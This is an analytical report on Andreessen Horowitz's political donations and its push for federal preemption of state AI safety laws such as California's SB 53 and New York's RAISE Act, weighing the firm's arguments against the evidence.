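Nobody outside the firm can add up its stakes in AI companies, because private companies do not have to publish who owns how much of them. Not Boring's *a16z*, a profile in a business newsletter, puts the AI companies the firm has backed at 44% of the value of all AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. That figure counts the whole value of each company, however small the firm's share, so it shows how widely the firm has invested but little about how much it owns.

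If the partners keep the usual fifth of profits, they would earn back roughly $100 million from a gain of just over half a per cent on the $90 billion the firm managed early in 2026. The gift would therefore have made financial sense even if the firm had paid for the whole launch and had only a modest chance of changing the law.

### A large investor speaking for small companies

Critics think the "Little Tech" language disguises these interests. Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, published *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) six days after the founders' essay appeared. He described the firm as "an investment portfolio" whose politics follow its holdings. He argued that the firm opposes big technology companies only when they compete with its start-ups, and is happy for them to buy those start-ups. The founders complained about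 blocked takeovers in their essay, which supports his point.

The essay also said that start-ups "do not show up" in Washington the way big companies do. That may have been true of start-ups in general, but by February 2026 the firm was regularly the first outsider that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides called about AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

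The firm says it funds AI politics partly because its startups cannot do the policy work themselves. Perault said that many of them are a few engineers with no lawyer or policy head, so they cannot follow bills in 50 states, let alone comply with them. McCune said that five people in a garage should not have to follow rules designed for a company with a thousand compliance staff. Perault answered the charge that the firm often sides with big companies by saying that its agenda "doesn't take a position on big little" and that the firm would not drop a good policy because large companies liked it too. He noted that the firm had opposed proposals for government licences to build advanced AI, which some large companies had promoted.

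The licensing example is a good one, because a licence would have protected the leading labs from the kind of company the firm funds. In the rest of the answer, the firm gives up part of its original claim. The founders had defined Little Tech by contrast with big companies, which they accused of using government to crush rivals. A year later, their policy staff welcomed an alliance of "big, medium, and little", and the firm shared an election fund with OpenAI's president. Small companies may well gain from the laws this alliance wants, but so would some of the largest AI developers.

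### Interest, belief and imitation

The firm's holdings make self-interest an obvious motive, and its staff don't entirely deny it. Casado admitted his bias, and McCune joked that he sounded as if he was "pitching my book" when he told lawmakers that the firm's interests matched the country's. The SB 1047 letter is the strongest documentary evidence for this motive, because in it the firm named its own portfolio among the companies at risk.

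*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a report for the Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry, surveys 18 of the firm's investments and concludes that weak rules would help its profits. One investment, Doublespeed, uses thousands of phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as posts by real people. However, Johnston chose the 18 for their notoriety, and the firm had put only $1 million into Doublespeed. Perault replies to such charges in general that the firm's funds run for ten years, so it loses money if "scammy" products turn the public against AI. That is true of the portfolio as a whole, but any single company can still gain from a gap in the law.

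The founders also held their views on technology and AI before SB 1047 and the super PAC, so they didn't invent them to fight the bill or justify the PAC. In October 2023 they discussed Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a defence of technology as the source of growth and abundance, in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). When Horowitz announced the firm's move into politics that December, he had already objected to laws that regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the calculations that SB 1047 later counted. By January 2024 a16z was promoting Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which warns of the danger of failing to pursue global dominance in AI. But the firm had been investing in AI for years by then, so we can't tell from the dates whether the founders' beliefs led to the investments or grew out of them.

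A better test is to look for issues on which the firm's beliefs and interests would lead to different priorities. A firm worried mainly about China might be expected to work hard on export controls, which limit the chips and other technology that Chinese companies can buy. McCune said on the podcast that the firm had instead spent most of its time on the regulation of models, and that its main concern about export rules was that they might stop American developers from releasing open models. His reasoning was also consistent with a fear of China, since he said other countries would use Chinese models if America locked up its own. He also supported limits on American investment in Chinese companies. Still, the firm put most of its effort into the issue that mattered most to its own companies, and the Little Tech Agenda mentions China by name only once. The fear of China is probably sincere,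 but it doesn't explain the firm's priorities very well.

The crypto campaign, rather than either motive, explains why the firm turned to a super PAC in 2025. In the summer of 2024 the firm already had the AI investments, the beliefs and a bill it badly wanted to stop, but it used letters, podcasts and a lobbyist. Leading the Future made Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders and copied Fairshake's bipartisan method. The day after the launch, Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it also planned scorecards for politicians, similar to Stand With Crypto's.

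Conway's return suggests how persuasive the crypto results had been. A major Democratic donor, he had given Fairshake $500,000. He broke with it in August 2024 in an angry email to the firm's founders and other crypto leaders, objecting to $12 million of advertisements for Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent. A year later he joined the firm in a new fund on the same model. The evidence that crypto money beat Brown is weak, but the donors only had to believe that the method worked, or that politicians thought it did. The defeat of the moratorium then gave them a reason to try the method on AI.

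## How much the firm gave, and to whom

In May 2026 The New York Times added up the federal donations that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had disclosed since the 2024 election. The total was $115.5 million, up from about $63 million in the 2024 cycle, according to Coinlive, a crypto news site. The Times opened its article with Andreessen's remark in 2000 that anyone who thought there was a lot of money in politics then hadn't "seen anything yet", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andreessen Horowitz Becomes Top Political Spender in Midterm Cycle with $115.5 Million*.

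### Where the money went

Two committees, one for AI and one for crypto, received 84% of the money.

| Recipient | Amount | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (AI) | $50.0m | 43% | $25m in late 2025, $25m in early 2026 |
| Fairshake and affiliates (crypto) | $47.5m | 41% | Over $23m on 6 November 2024, the rest in late 2025 |
| MAGA Inc. (Trump's super PAC) | $12.0m | 10% | Partly in spring 2025 |
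| Republican National Committee | $0.9m | 1% | 2025–26 |
| Other parties, committees and candidates | $5.1m | 4% | Throughout |

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Ithildin's *Marc Andreessen*, a weaker source compiled from public records, dates Andreessen's $12.5 million to August, the month Leading the Future launched. The second $25 million appeared in a filing of 15 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

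Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists all four payments as personal gifts, $25 million from each founder, and shows nothing from the firm. That is probably right, but trackers can misidentify the donor, just as many accounts credited the founders with the firm's 2024 gifts to Fairshake.

Sources also disagree about who made the next gift to Fairshake. a16z crypto's *A long-term view of crypto policy* announced it as the firm's own contribution, while LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, credits it to the founders. LittleSis's total for each founder reaches $33.5 million on 6 November 2024, up from the $22 million that Follow the Crypto shows at the end of May, so each founder's share was $11.5 million. The attribution determines whether the money appears in a list of corporate donors or a list of rich individuals, but it hardly matters for the firm's influence,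 since the two founders lead the firm.

The rest of the crypto money, about $24 million, came a year later. According to Ithildin, Andreessen gave $11.9 million in December 2025, which would be about half of it.

The firm and its founders gave MAGA Inc. $12 million, according to Engadget. The Revolving Door Project says Andreessen gave $3 million in spring 2025. Andreessen also gave the Republican National Committee $900,000, which seems to be the legal maximum. The limits for a national party committee and its three special accounts total $886,000 over two years, and the $900,000 figure is presumably rounded.

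### The last $5 million

A list of gifts that Follow the Crypto compiled from filings up to April 2026 accounts for most of the remaining $5.1 million. The largest recipient was the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, with $1.75 million. An earlier version of the list shows only $250,000 of that, so the other $1.5 million probably came in early 2026. The Republican committee for Senate races received $479,534 and its Democratic counterpart $188,600. Three Republican groups that work on House races received a total of about $618,000.

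Candidates, their joint fundraising committees and their leadership PACs (funds that politicians use to help colleagues) received about $2 million. Legal limits apply to these gifts, so several partners often gave to the same person at about the same time. Within four days in February 2025, Andreessen, Horowitz and Chris Dixon each gave the maximum of $7,000 to French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee. On 22 September that year, Horowitz, his wife Felicia and Dixon each gave $7,000 to Pete Aguilar, a member of the House Democratic leadership. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, received $14,000, and Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat, received $21,000.

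These smaller gifts total about $5 million, which matches the gap in the Times's figures, but the match is partly coincidence. Follow the Crypto includes gifts from Dixon and other partners, while the Times counted only the firm and its founders. Follow the Crypto's list may also count some money twice, once when a joint fundraising committee receives it and again when a candidate does. The list also misses some gifts, since it shows only $6 million for MAGA Inc. and $123,900 for the Republican National Committee.

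The firm's gifts to candidates were fairly bipartisan, but its gifts to party organisations heavily favoured Republicans. Republican committees and super PACs, including MAGA Inc., received almost $16 million, more than 80 times as much as the Democratic Senate committee. The Times therefore classed the founders as Republican donors. It applies a party label to anyone who has given at least $10 million to committees tied to that party, according to a Spanish-language version of its final list, Zdun and Schleifer's *¿Cuáles son los mayores donantes de la campaña de las midterms 2026?* (2026). Without the MAGA Inc. donations, the founders would have fallen well short of that threshold. The label is also a poor guide to the $97.5 million for Fairshake and Leading the Future, which each support candidates from both parties.

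### What changed after 2024

The firm gave $52.5 million more in this cycle than in the last, by the Times's figures. Its crypto giving hardly changed, rising from about $47 million in 2024 to $47.5 million, and its giving outside crypto and AI rose by about $2 million. The $50 million it gave to Leading the Future accounts for 95% of the increase, which suggests that the firm kept up its crypto campaign and added an AI campaign of about the same size.

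That conclusion depends on when the cycle begins. The firm announced its gift of over $23 million to Fairshake and its affiliates on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, and the filings date it to 6 November. It came too late to affect the 2024 races, and the firm said it was for the 2026 midterms. The Times began its count on 5 November 2024 and so included the gift in the 2026 cycle, but the FEC's two-year periods follow the calendar, which puts the gift in the 2024 cycle.

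The table shows both methods, with the gift rounded to $23 million.

| | 2024 cycle | 2026 cycle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cycle starts after the last election** | | | |
| Crypto | $47m | $47.5m | +$0.5m |
| AI | none | $50m | +$50m |
| Other | $16m | $18m | +$2m |
| Total | $63m | $115.5m | +$52.5m |
| **Cycle follows the calendar** | | | |
| Crypto | $70m | $24.5m | −$45.5m |
| AI | none | $50m | +$50m |
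| Other | $16m | $18m | +$2m |
| Total | $86m | $92.5m | +$6.5m |

Counted by calendar date, the firm's total rose by less than 8%, and giving to AI causes mostly replaced giving to crypto. Crypto's share of the 2026 total falls from 41% to about 26%, and AI's rises from 43% to about 54%.

The Times's method better shows what the money was for. Fairshake could not have used the gift in the 2024 elections, and the firm had said in advance that the money was for the midterms. Other crypto donors also gave in the last weeks of 2024. Jump Crypto, for example, gave Fairshake another $10 million on 24 December, according to LittleSis.

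Counting the money by calendar date better shows when the firm changed its priorities. It decided on nearly half of its crypto money for the midterms before the 2024 presidential election was decided, and nine months before Leading the Future existed. From January 2025 onwards, it gave about twice as much for AI as for crypto. It still gave Fairshake another $24 million or so after it had started to fund AI, so neither way of counting suggests that it lost interest in crypto.

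### From first place to fourth

The firm led the Times's ranking in May and was still first on 28 August, when the Times published a longer list that appears in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). By mid-October the firm was no longer first. The October figures in the table come from Zdun and Schleifer, except the two marked AFP, which come from the news agency's analysis in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*.

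| Donor | May | Late August | Mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | $115.5m | $115.3m | Over $113m (AFP) |
| George and Alex Soros | $102.9m | $103.7m | $103.4m |
| Elon Musk | $85.0m | $90.5m | $445.6m |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8m | $93.8m | $110.4m |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein | Not in top four | $70.0m | $150.0m |
| One Nation | Not in top four | $75.7m | Almost $138m (AFP) |

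George Soros is an investor and the best-known Democratic donor, and his son Alex gives with him. Yass is a financier, and the Uihleins own a packaging and supplies company. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave most of his money in the last few months of the campaign. Much of it went to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost. One Nation is a nonprofit that funds the Senate Leadership Fund and does not disclose its donors.

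The firm ranked fourth among the 15 donors in AFP's analysis, behind Musk, One Nation and the Uihleins. It ranks third if nonprofits are left out because they pass on other people's money. Musk gave nearly four times as much as the firm. Al Jazeera's late-October list of the 50 largest donors, reprinted in Dominican Republic Post's *Tracking the money* (2026), totaled $2.77 billion, of which the firm gave about 4%.

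The firm lost its lead because it stopped giving while others gave more. The Times's total for it was slightly lower in August than in May, probably because of refunds or corrections. AFP's figure of over $113 million is lower still, but AFP started its count a day later than the Times. It also put the Fairshake money at $46.8 million instead of $47.5 million, possibly because it left out gifts to Fairshake's affiliates. The firm and its founders had therefore given between $113 million and $116 million by mid-October, nearly all of it by the spring.

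The October totals for every donor are minimums because they leave out the last three weeks before the vote. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) cites a CNBC analysis that found 22 super PACs formed in the last ten weeks of the campaign and spent about $637 million.

### How the method produced the lead

The firm's first place in May depended partly on the date from which the Times started counting. The firm was $12.6 million ahead of Soros, but more than $23 million of its total came from the gift of 6 November 2024. If the count had started on 1 January 2025, the firm would have had about $92.5 million and Soros would have been first, assuming he gave little in the last weeks of 2024. The Times used the January date for a separate count of Musk's giving, which Stanciuc (2026) summarised in *'I've done enough'*.

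The other choice behind the "largest donor" label was to count the two founders and their firm as one donor. The Times groups married couples, affiliated organisations and business partners who give together. Half of $115.5 million is about $58 million, so neither founder alone would have come close to Soros, Musk or Yass. The grouping makes sense here because the founders gave equal amounts to the same super PACs, often in the same filing, for aims they had announced together.

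Cameron's ranking uses a different method. It follows OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, and covers only gifts to groups outside the candidates' campaigns. Its top five are Musk, Richard Uihlein, Yass, the casino owner Miriam Adelson and Michael Bloomberg, who is fifth with $57.9 million. The list includes neither founder, but it also leaves out Soros, whose total in the Times is much larger than Bloomberg's here. Grouping therefore cannot be the only difference between the two sources.

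### Money outside the totals

All these counts leave out gifts to nonprofits that keep their donors secret. If the firm gave to one, the money would appear in FEC records only if the nonprofit then gave it to a super PAC, and it would be listed under the nonprofit's name. The politicians who benefit may know more than the public does. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who campaigns for tighter rules, told Al Jazeera that such money is "not dark to the politicians."

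Zdun and Schleifer also exclude committees that register only with a state. The Times's wider count for Musk, which also used state records and tax filings, came to $474 million. That was $28 million more than his federal total, even though the wider count covered a period that began almost two months later. State races could matter more to the firm than to most large donors because it wants to limit state AI laws. Americans for Financial Reform, a group that wants stricter regulation of finance, warns that totals based on super PACs miss gifts made directly to candidates. The Times's figure includes such gifts to federal candidates because it covers all kinds of federal contributions.

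These donations do not include lobbying. *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* describes a bipartisan in-house team whose work now extends from finance and technology to the annual defence bill. The $1.49 million is little more than 1% of what the firm and its founders donated, but it pays for regular contact with the officials who write the rules, so it is a poor measure of how much influence the firm gains from lobbying.

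## The AI rules the firm wants

Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to make the rules for building AI models, and the states to punish people who use those models to do harm. It gathered its demands in December 2025 in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which has nine "pillars". Four, on worker training, infrastructure, research and the government's own use of AI, have little to do with state laws. The other five concern who would regulate AI companies and what those companies would have to do.

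Leading the Future's main goal, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), is to elect candidates from both parties who support a federal AI policy and so prevent a different approach in each state. In late 2025 it launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national approach, as Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reported. Many different federal laws would fit that description, so the firm's own papers are a better guide to what it wants.

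### Building and using

The firm's central idea is that the law should regulate what people do with AI, not how companies build it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), the firm's head of AI policy compares models to hammers. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but no separate law governs how toolmakers make them.

Eight days later, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), he developed this into a division of powers between the federal government and the states. The federal government would make all laws on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models" and decide who is liable for what models produce and for their use of other people's intellectual property. States would keep enforcing their own criminal, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust laws. In the roadmap, the firm adds children's safety and mental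 health to the states' list, says states may take the lead on insurance and education, and leaves state courts free to hear injury claims.

If a start-up in Texas sold a hiring tool to an employer in Colorado and the tool marked down older applicants, Colorado could still sue the employer for age discrimination under the firm's plan. But it could not make the start-up test the tool for bias before selling it. Colorado's AI act of 2024 imposed duties of that kind, and *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) lists it among the state laws that may go too far. The roadmap doesn't settle whether Colorado could make the employer do the testing. In practice, the plan would mostly let states penalize harm after it happens but not require developers to take precautions beforehand.

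The firm wants governments to enforce existing law harder. It asks Congress to give agencies the money and technical staff to bring AI cases, and to direct those agencies to look for harms that no current law covers. It wants any new laws to address only "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. It also wants judges in negligence cases to consider whether the defendant took good-faith precautions suited to its size, which would help small companies most. In March 2025, the firm asked the White House to confirm that copyright law lets developers train models on existing works (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*).

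### The duties the firm would accept

The firm would let Congress require developers to publish a short list of "AI model facts", which it compares to the nutrition label on food:

- who built the model
- when it came out, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

Nothing on the list concerns safety. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault objects to wider mandates that cover training data, safety tests and "predictions about speculative harms", arguing that they tell users little and could overwhelm start-ups. His view of what users need is reasonable for people choosing a chatbot, but state disclosure laws also serve regulators and outside researchers, who want to know whether a company has looked for dangerous abilities and what it found.

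The roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for national security risks, such as the ability to help with biological attacks or evade human control. The firm does not propose requiring developers to submit their models or to delay a release if a test goes badly. It also wants an exception to antitrust law so that AI companies can warn each other about criminals who misuse their models.

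Its proposals on children are more demanding. Children under 13 could use AI services only with a parent's consent. For users aged 13 to 17, companies would have to offer parents controls over privacy, content and hours of use, and tell the child that the system is not a human or a licensed therapist. They would also need procedures for users who talk about suicide, including refusing to describe methods and referring them to a crisis service. But the protections for teenagers apply only "when providers know users are minors". The firm doesn't ask companies to check users' ages, so a company could avoid much of the duty by never asking.

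### Which companies count as small

SB 1047, the California bill that the firm fought in 2024, covered models whose training exceeded a certain cost and amount of computing. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), the firm rejected both tests. Training costs are hard to assign because developers increasingly build on each other's models. If one company spends $40 million on a model and another spends $10 million refining it, lawmakers have to decide whose spending counts. The paper's most extreme example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by refining one of Meta's. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost close to $1 billion.

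Limits on computing or model size also go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Two years later, most commercial models would have exceeded that limit.

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a threshold based on a company's revenue, which is easy to measure and shows whether the company can afford lawyers. They mention cutoffs of $550 billion, from a bill in Congress about large technology platforms, and $100 billion, from a Texas proposal. They call a Colorado proposal of $5 million too low. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic each took in far less than $100 billion a year, so a cutoff at that level would have exempted both, although they were building some of the most powerful models in the world. The firm owns part of OpenAI. Its case against cost thresholds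 is good, but its examples of revenue thresholds would exempt large companies as well as small ones.

By December 2025 the firm had partly changed its approach. The roadmap would exempt "less powerful models" from the disclosure rules. It doesn't specify how to measure a model's power, so it brings back the problem that Appenzeller and Perault described in May.

### The ten-year moratorium

Before the firm published its roadmap, Congress had considered a much blunter form of preemption. On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause, reprinted in full in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate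 commerce. An automated decision system could be any statistical model that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision.

The clause made two exceptions. States could enforce provisions that carried a criminal penalty, and they could keep laws that mainly made AI easier to adopt if those laws imposed no special requirements or unreasonable fees on it. The text joined these conditions with "and", so a general consumer law did not clearly qualify just because it treated AI like other software. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, notes that the first Senate version dropped the exception for criminal laws.

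The clause went well beyond the firm's own division of powers, under which states should police uses of AI. According to the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the clause, it would have stopped states from enforcing rules on uses such as deepfakes in election campaigns and automated decisions in health care and insurance. The firm still supported the clause, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz.

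The firm may have played a larger part in the provision than other companies did. One unnamed technology lobbyist, from a rival part of the industry, told Obsolete for *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* that the provision came from the firm, and that the biggest companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. Obsolete itself traces the idea to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Perault discussed the option in February 2025, citing a House task force.

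OpenAI had asked the White House that spring for preemption with a "purely voluntary" national framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that a patchwork of state rules "would probably be a real mess". The venture capital industry's trade body also expressed "strong support" for the full ten years in a letter to the Senate's Republican leader (NVCA, 2025).

#### The link to broadband money

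Budget bills can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes, but only if their contents mainly concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The money would go through an existing $42.45 billion programme that pays for internet connections in poorly served areas.

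Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that took some of the $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the Commerce Department could also take back money it had already promised. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in broadband money at stake and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are talking to AI. The drafters later clarified the text to bring it closer to Cruz's reading, according to Obsolete. A state could refuse the new money and keep its laws, but accepting any of it would put the state's whole share of the larger fund at risk.

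That version would have put the least pressure on the states that worried the firm most. Obsolete calculated that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the programme, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget but 0.3% of New York's. New York and California could easily have turned down the new money.

#### The vote

The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause that exempted some state laws, including ones on children's online safety. The deal collapsed during the final round of votes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause; only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

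The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was among senators. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reports that Cruz voted to strike his own text, and other supporters also had little to gain from defending a clause that was about to lose. Still, Cruz could not find the votes in a Senate his party controlled. In December lawmakers also kept preemption out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), and the firm published its roadmap later that month.

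### What would happen to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two state laws passed since the moratorium failed are examples of what the firm's plan would change. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws cover models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and their main safety duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

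The firm had fought a tougher version of the New York law. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers write a safety protocol, describe their tests in detail and use "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, and fines could have reached $30 million. That summer the firm and Y Combinator, another start-up investor, backed a lobbying campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

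Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the changes weakened the reporting rules and cut the penalties. They also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, which had been one of the firm's main objections.

The table compares the two laws as signed and amended with the firm's roadmap.

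| Developer's duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Under the firm's roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Ends, with no federal equivalent |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Yes | Yes | Five similar facts, under federal law |
| Publish a summary of its risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Ends, though a federal office might run its own tests |
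| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Probably ends, with no federal equivalent |
| Protect staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Unclear, since this is partly employment law |
| Pay fines for violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | End along with the duties |

The firm's five facts closely match the basic disclosures required by California's SB 53: a model's release date, languages, intended uses, kinds of output and conditions of use. The firm would therefore keep the part of the law that helps customers compare products and drop nearly all of the part about catastrophic risk. Large developers could keep publishing safety plans, as several did before any law required it, but no state could fine them for not following those plans.

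The House moratorium would have gone further, because it would not have replaced the state duties with federal ones. Its exception for criminal penalties would not have covered either law, since both rely on civil fines.

Leading the Future now says it supports the RAISE Act as signed. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that this proves the group does not oppose state laws in general. That support is hard to reconcile with the firm's roadmap, which would eliminate most of the act. The group may see the New York law as tolerable until Congress acts, or as a possible model for a federal law. If it sees the law as a model, the super PAC would accept stricter federal rules than its largest funder has proposed.

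### Fifty rulebooks

The firm's main argument for preemption is that following different laws in every state is costly for start-ups, many of which have no lawyer. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and more than 1,500 in the first months of 2026. Most bills never become law, so these counts are a better measure of how many proposals a company has to track than of how many laws it has to follow. In 2024 the states enacted a little over 100 AI laws.

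The firm has little direct evidence of what those laws cost. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. The study supports the claim that heavy rules hurt small companies more, and suggests that a uniform rule can do so too. It doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork, because the law gave the whole European Union a single rulebook in place of separate national ones. They also cite an official estimate that a California bill on automated decisions might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure was for local government agencies.

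By April 2026 the firm had acknowledged the problem. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault complain that judges who must weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws "have almost nothing to work with". The same lack of data weakens the firm's case to Congress. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that companies report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department.

Opponents reply that state laws differ but don't conflict. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for two AI laws that a company could not obey together. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a contradiction. A company can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere. This is a good reply to the claim that the laws conflict, but it is weaker against complaints about cost, because someone still has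 to read 57 definitions and work out which rule is strictest.

The better reply is that the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up with five engineers has almost nothing to do under either law. The firm recommended the same kind of threshold, but a higher one. Small companies could still suffer if the laws discouraged a large developer from releasing an open model they depend on. That risk was more serious under the first RAISE bill, which could have blocked a release, than under rules about publishing and reporting.

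The start-up argument is therefore strongest against state laws that also cover small companies, such as rules for every company that sells a hiring tool. It gives Congress a reason to exempt small companies or agree on common definitions, but much less reason to remove safety duties from the largest developers.

### Interstate commerce

The firm also argues that some state AI laws may already be unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts infer from this that a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a judge strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

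The biggest obstacle for the firm is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, wherever they were raised. Farmers could change all their operations, set aside some of them for California, or stop selling there. The Court held that compliance costs alone were not enough to make the law invalid.

Perault and Ramaswamy answer that AI developers lack those choices. Anyone can download an open model and offer it in New York, even if its maker forbids that, and a company cannot write a safety plan for New York alone. Many AI products are free, so the maker has no price to raise. The point about open models is the strongest, because their makers cannot control where others offer them, while a company that runs its model as an online service can at least try to block users by location. The point about price is weaker because, as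 they concede, a judge might regard giving a product away as just a company's preferred way of doing business.

The argument has some chance in court. Six of the nine justices in the pork case wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and four of them would have struck down California's law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI act partly on these grounds. But the argument only concerns which laws a state may pass. Congress plainly has the power to regulate AI, and that power is no particular reason to choose light rules over strict ones.

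### Competition with China

In February 2025 Perault argued that if state rules slow American developers, users will get their AI from other countries, possibly including China. He noted that Texas and California had not set policy for the space race, and said DeepSeek's new model had shown that the danger was "our current reality". Leading the Future's leaders make a similar case for rapid development and light regulation, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

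DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that a patchwork of state regulation helps Chinese competitors. When its model appeared in January 2025, no state had a safety law in force for the most powerful models, and Newsom had vetoed the best-known bill that would have created one.

Obsolete adds that China has narrowed the gap with the United States despite regulating AI more strictly. In June 2025, for example, Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exams. China's record shows that a country can make fast progress under strict rules, though it might have moved faster without them. For judging the two existing state laws, this comparison is less useful than an estimate of how much a safety plan and some incident reports would slow a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The firm hasn't offered one.

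### Whether existing law is enough

The firm says that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and using software is no defense for an employer who discriminates. This is largely right, and many AI-specific laws on such subjects may add little except clearer wording.

Relying on existing law works less well for rare disasters. Someone who uses AI to build a biological weapon already commits a serious crime, but a trial afterwards can't undo the deaths. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply earlier, when a developer may know that its model could help such a person and the government may not. The firm's own roadmap also goes beyond existing law by proposing new duties for children's safety and federal tests for dangerous abilities.

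Lawsuits might fill part of the gap, since the firm would let state courts hear injury claims, and a developer that fears a large award has a reason to be careful. But that protection could shrink. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

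Perault and Ramaswamy raise a serious objection to the state laws, which is that nobody has shown that safety protocols and disclosures make models safer. A careless company could produce all the required documents, and a small one might neglect everyday problems to write about unlikely catastrophes. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little experience to test this against. But the objection also applies to the firm's alternative, because nobody has shown that existing law would make developers take enough care.

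### What would replace the state laws

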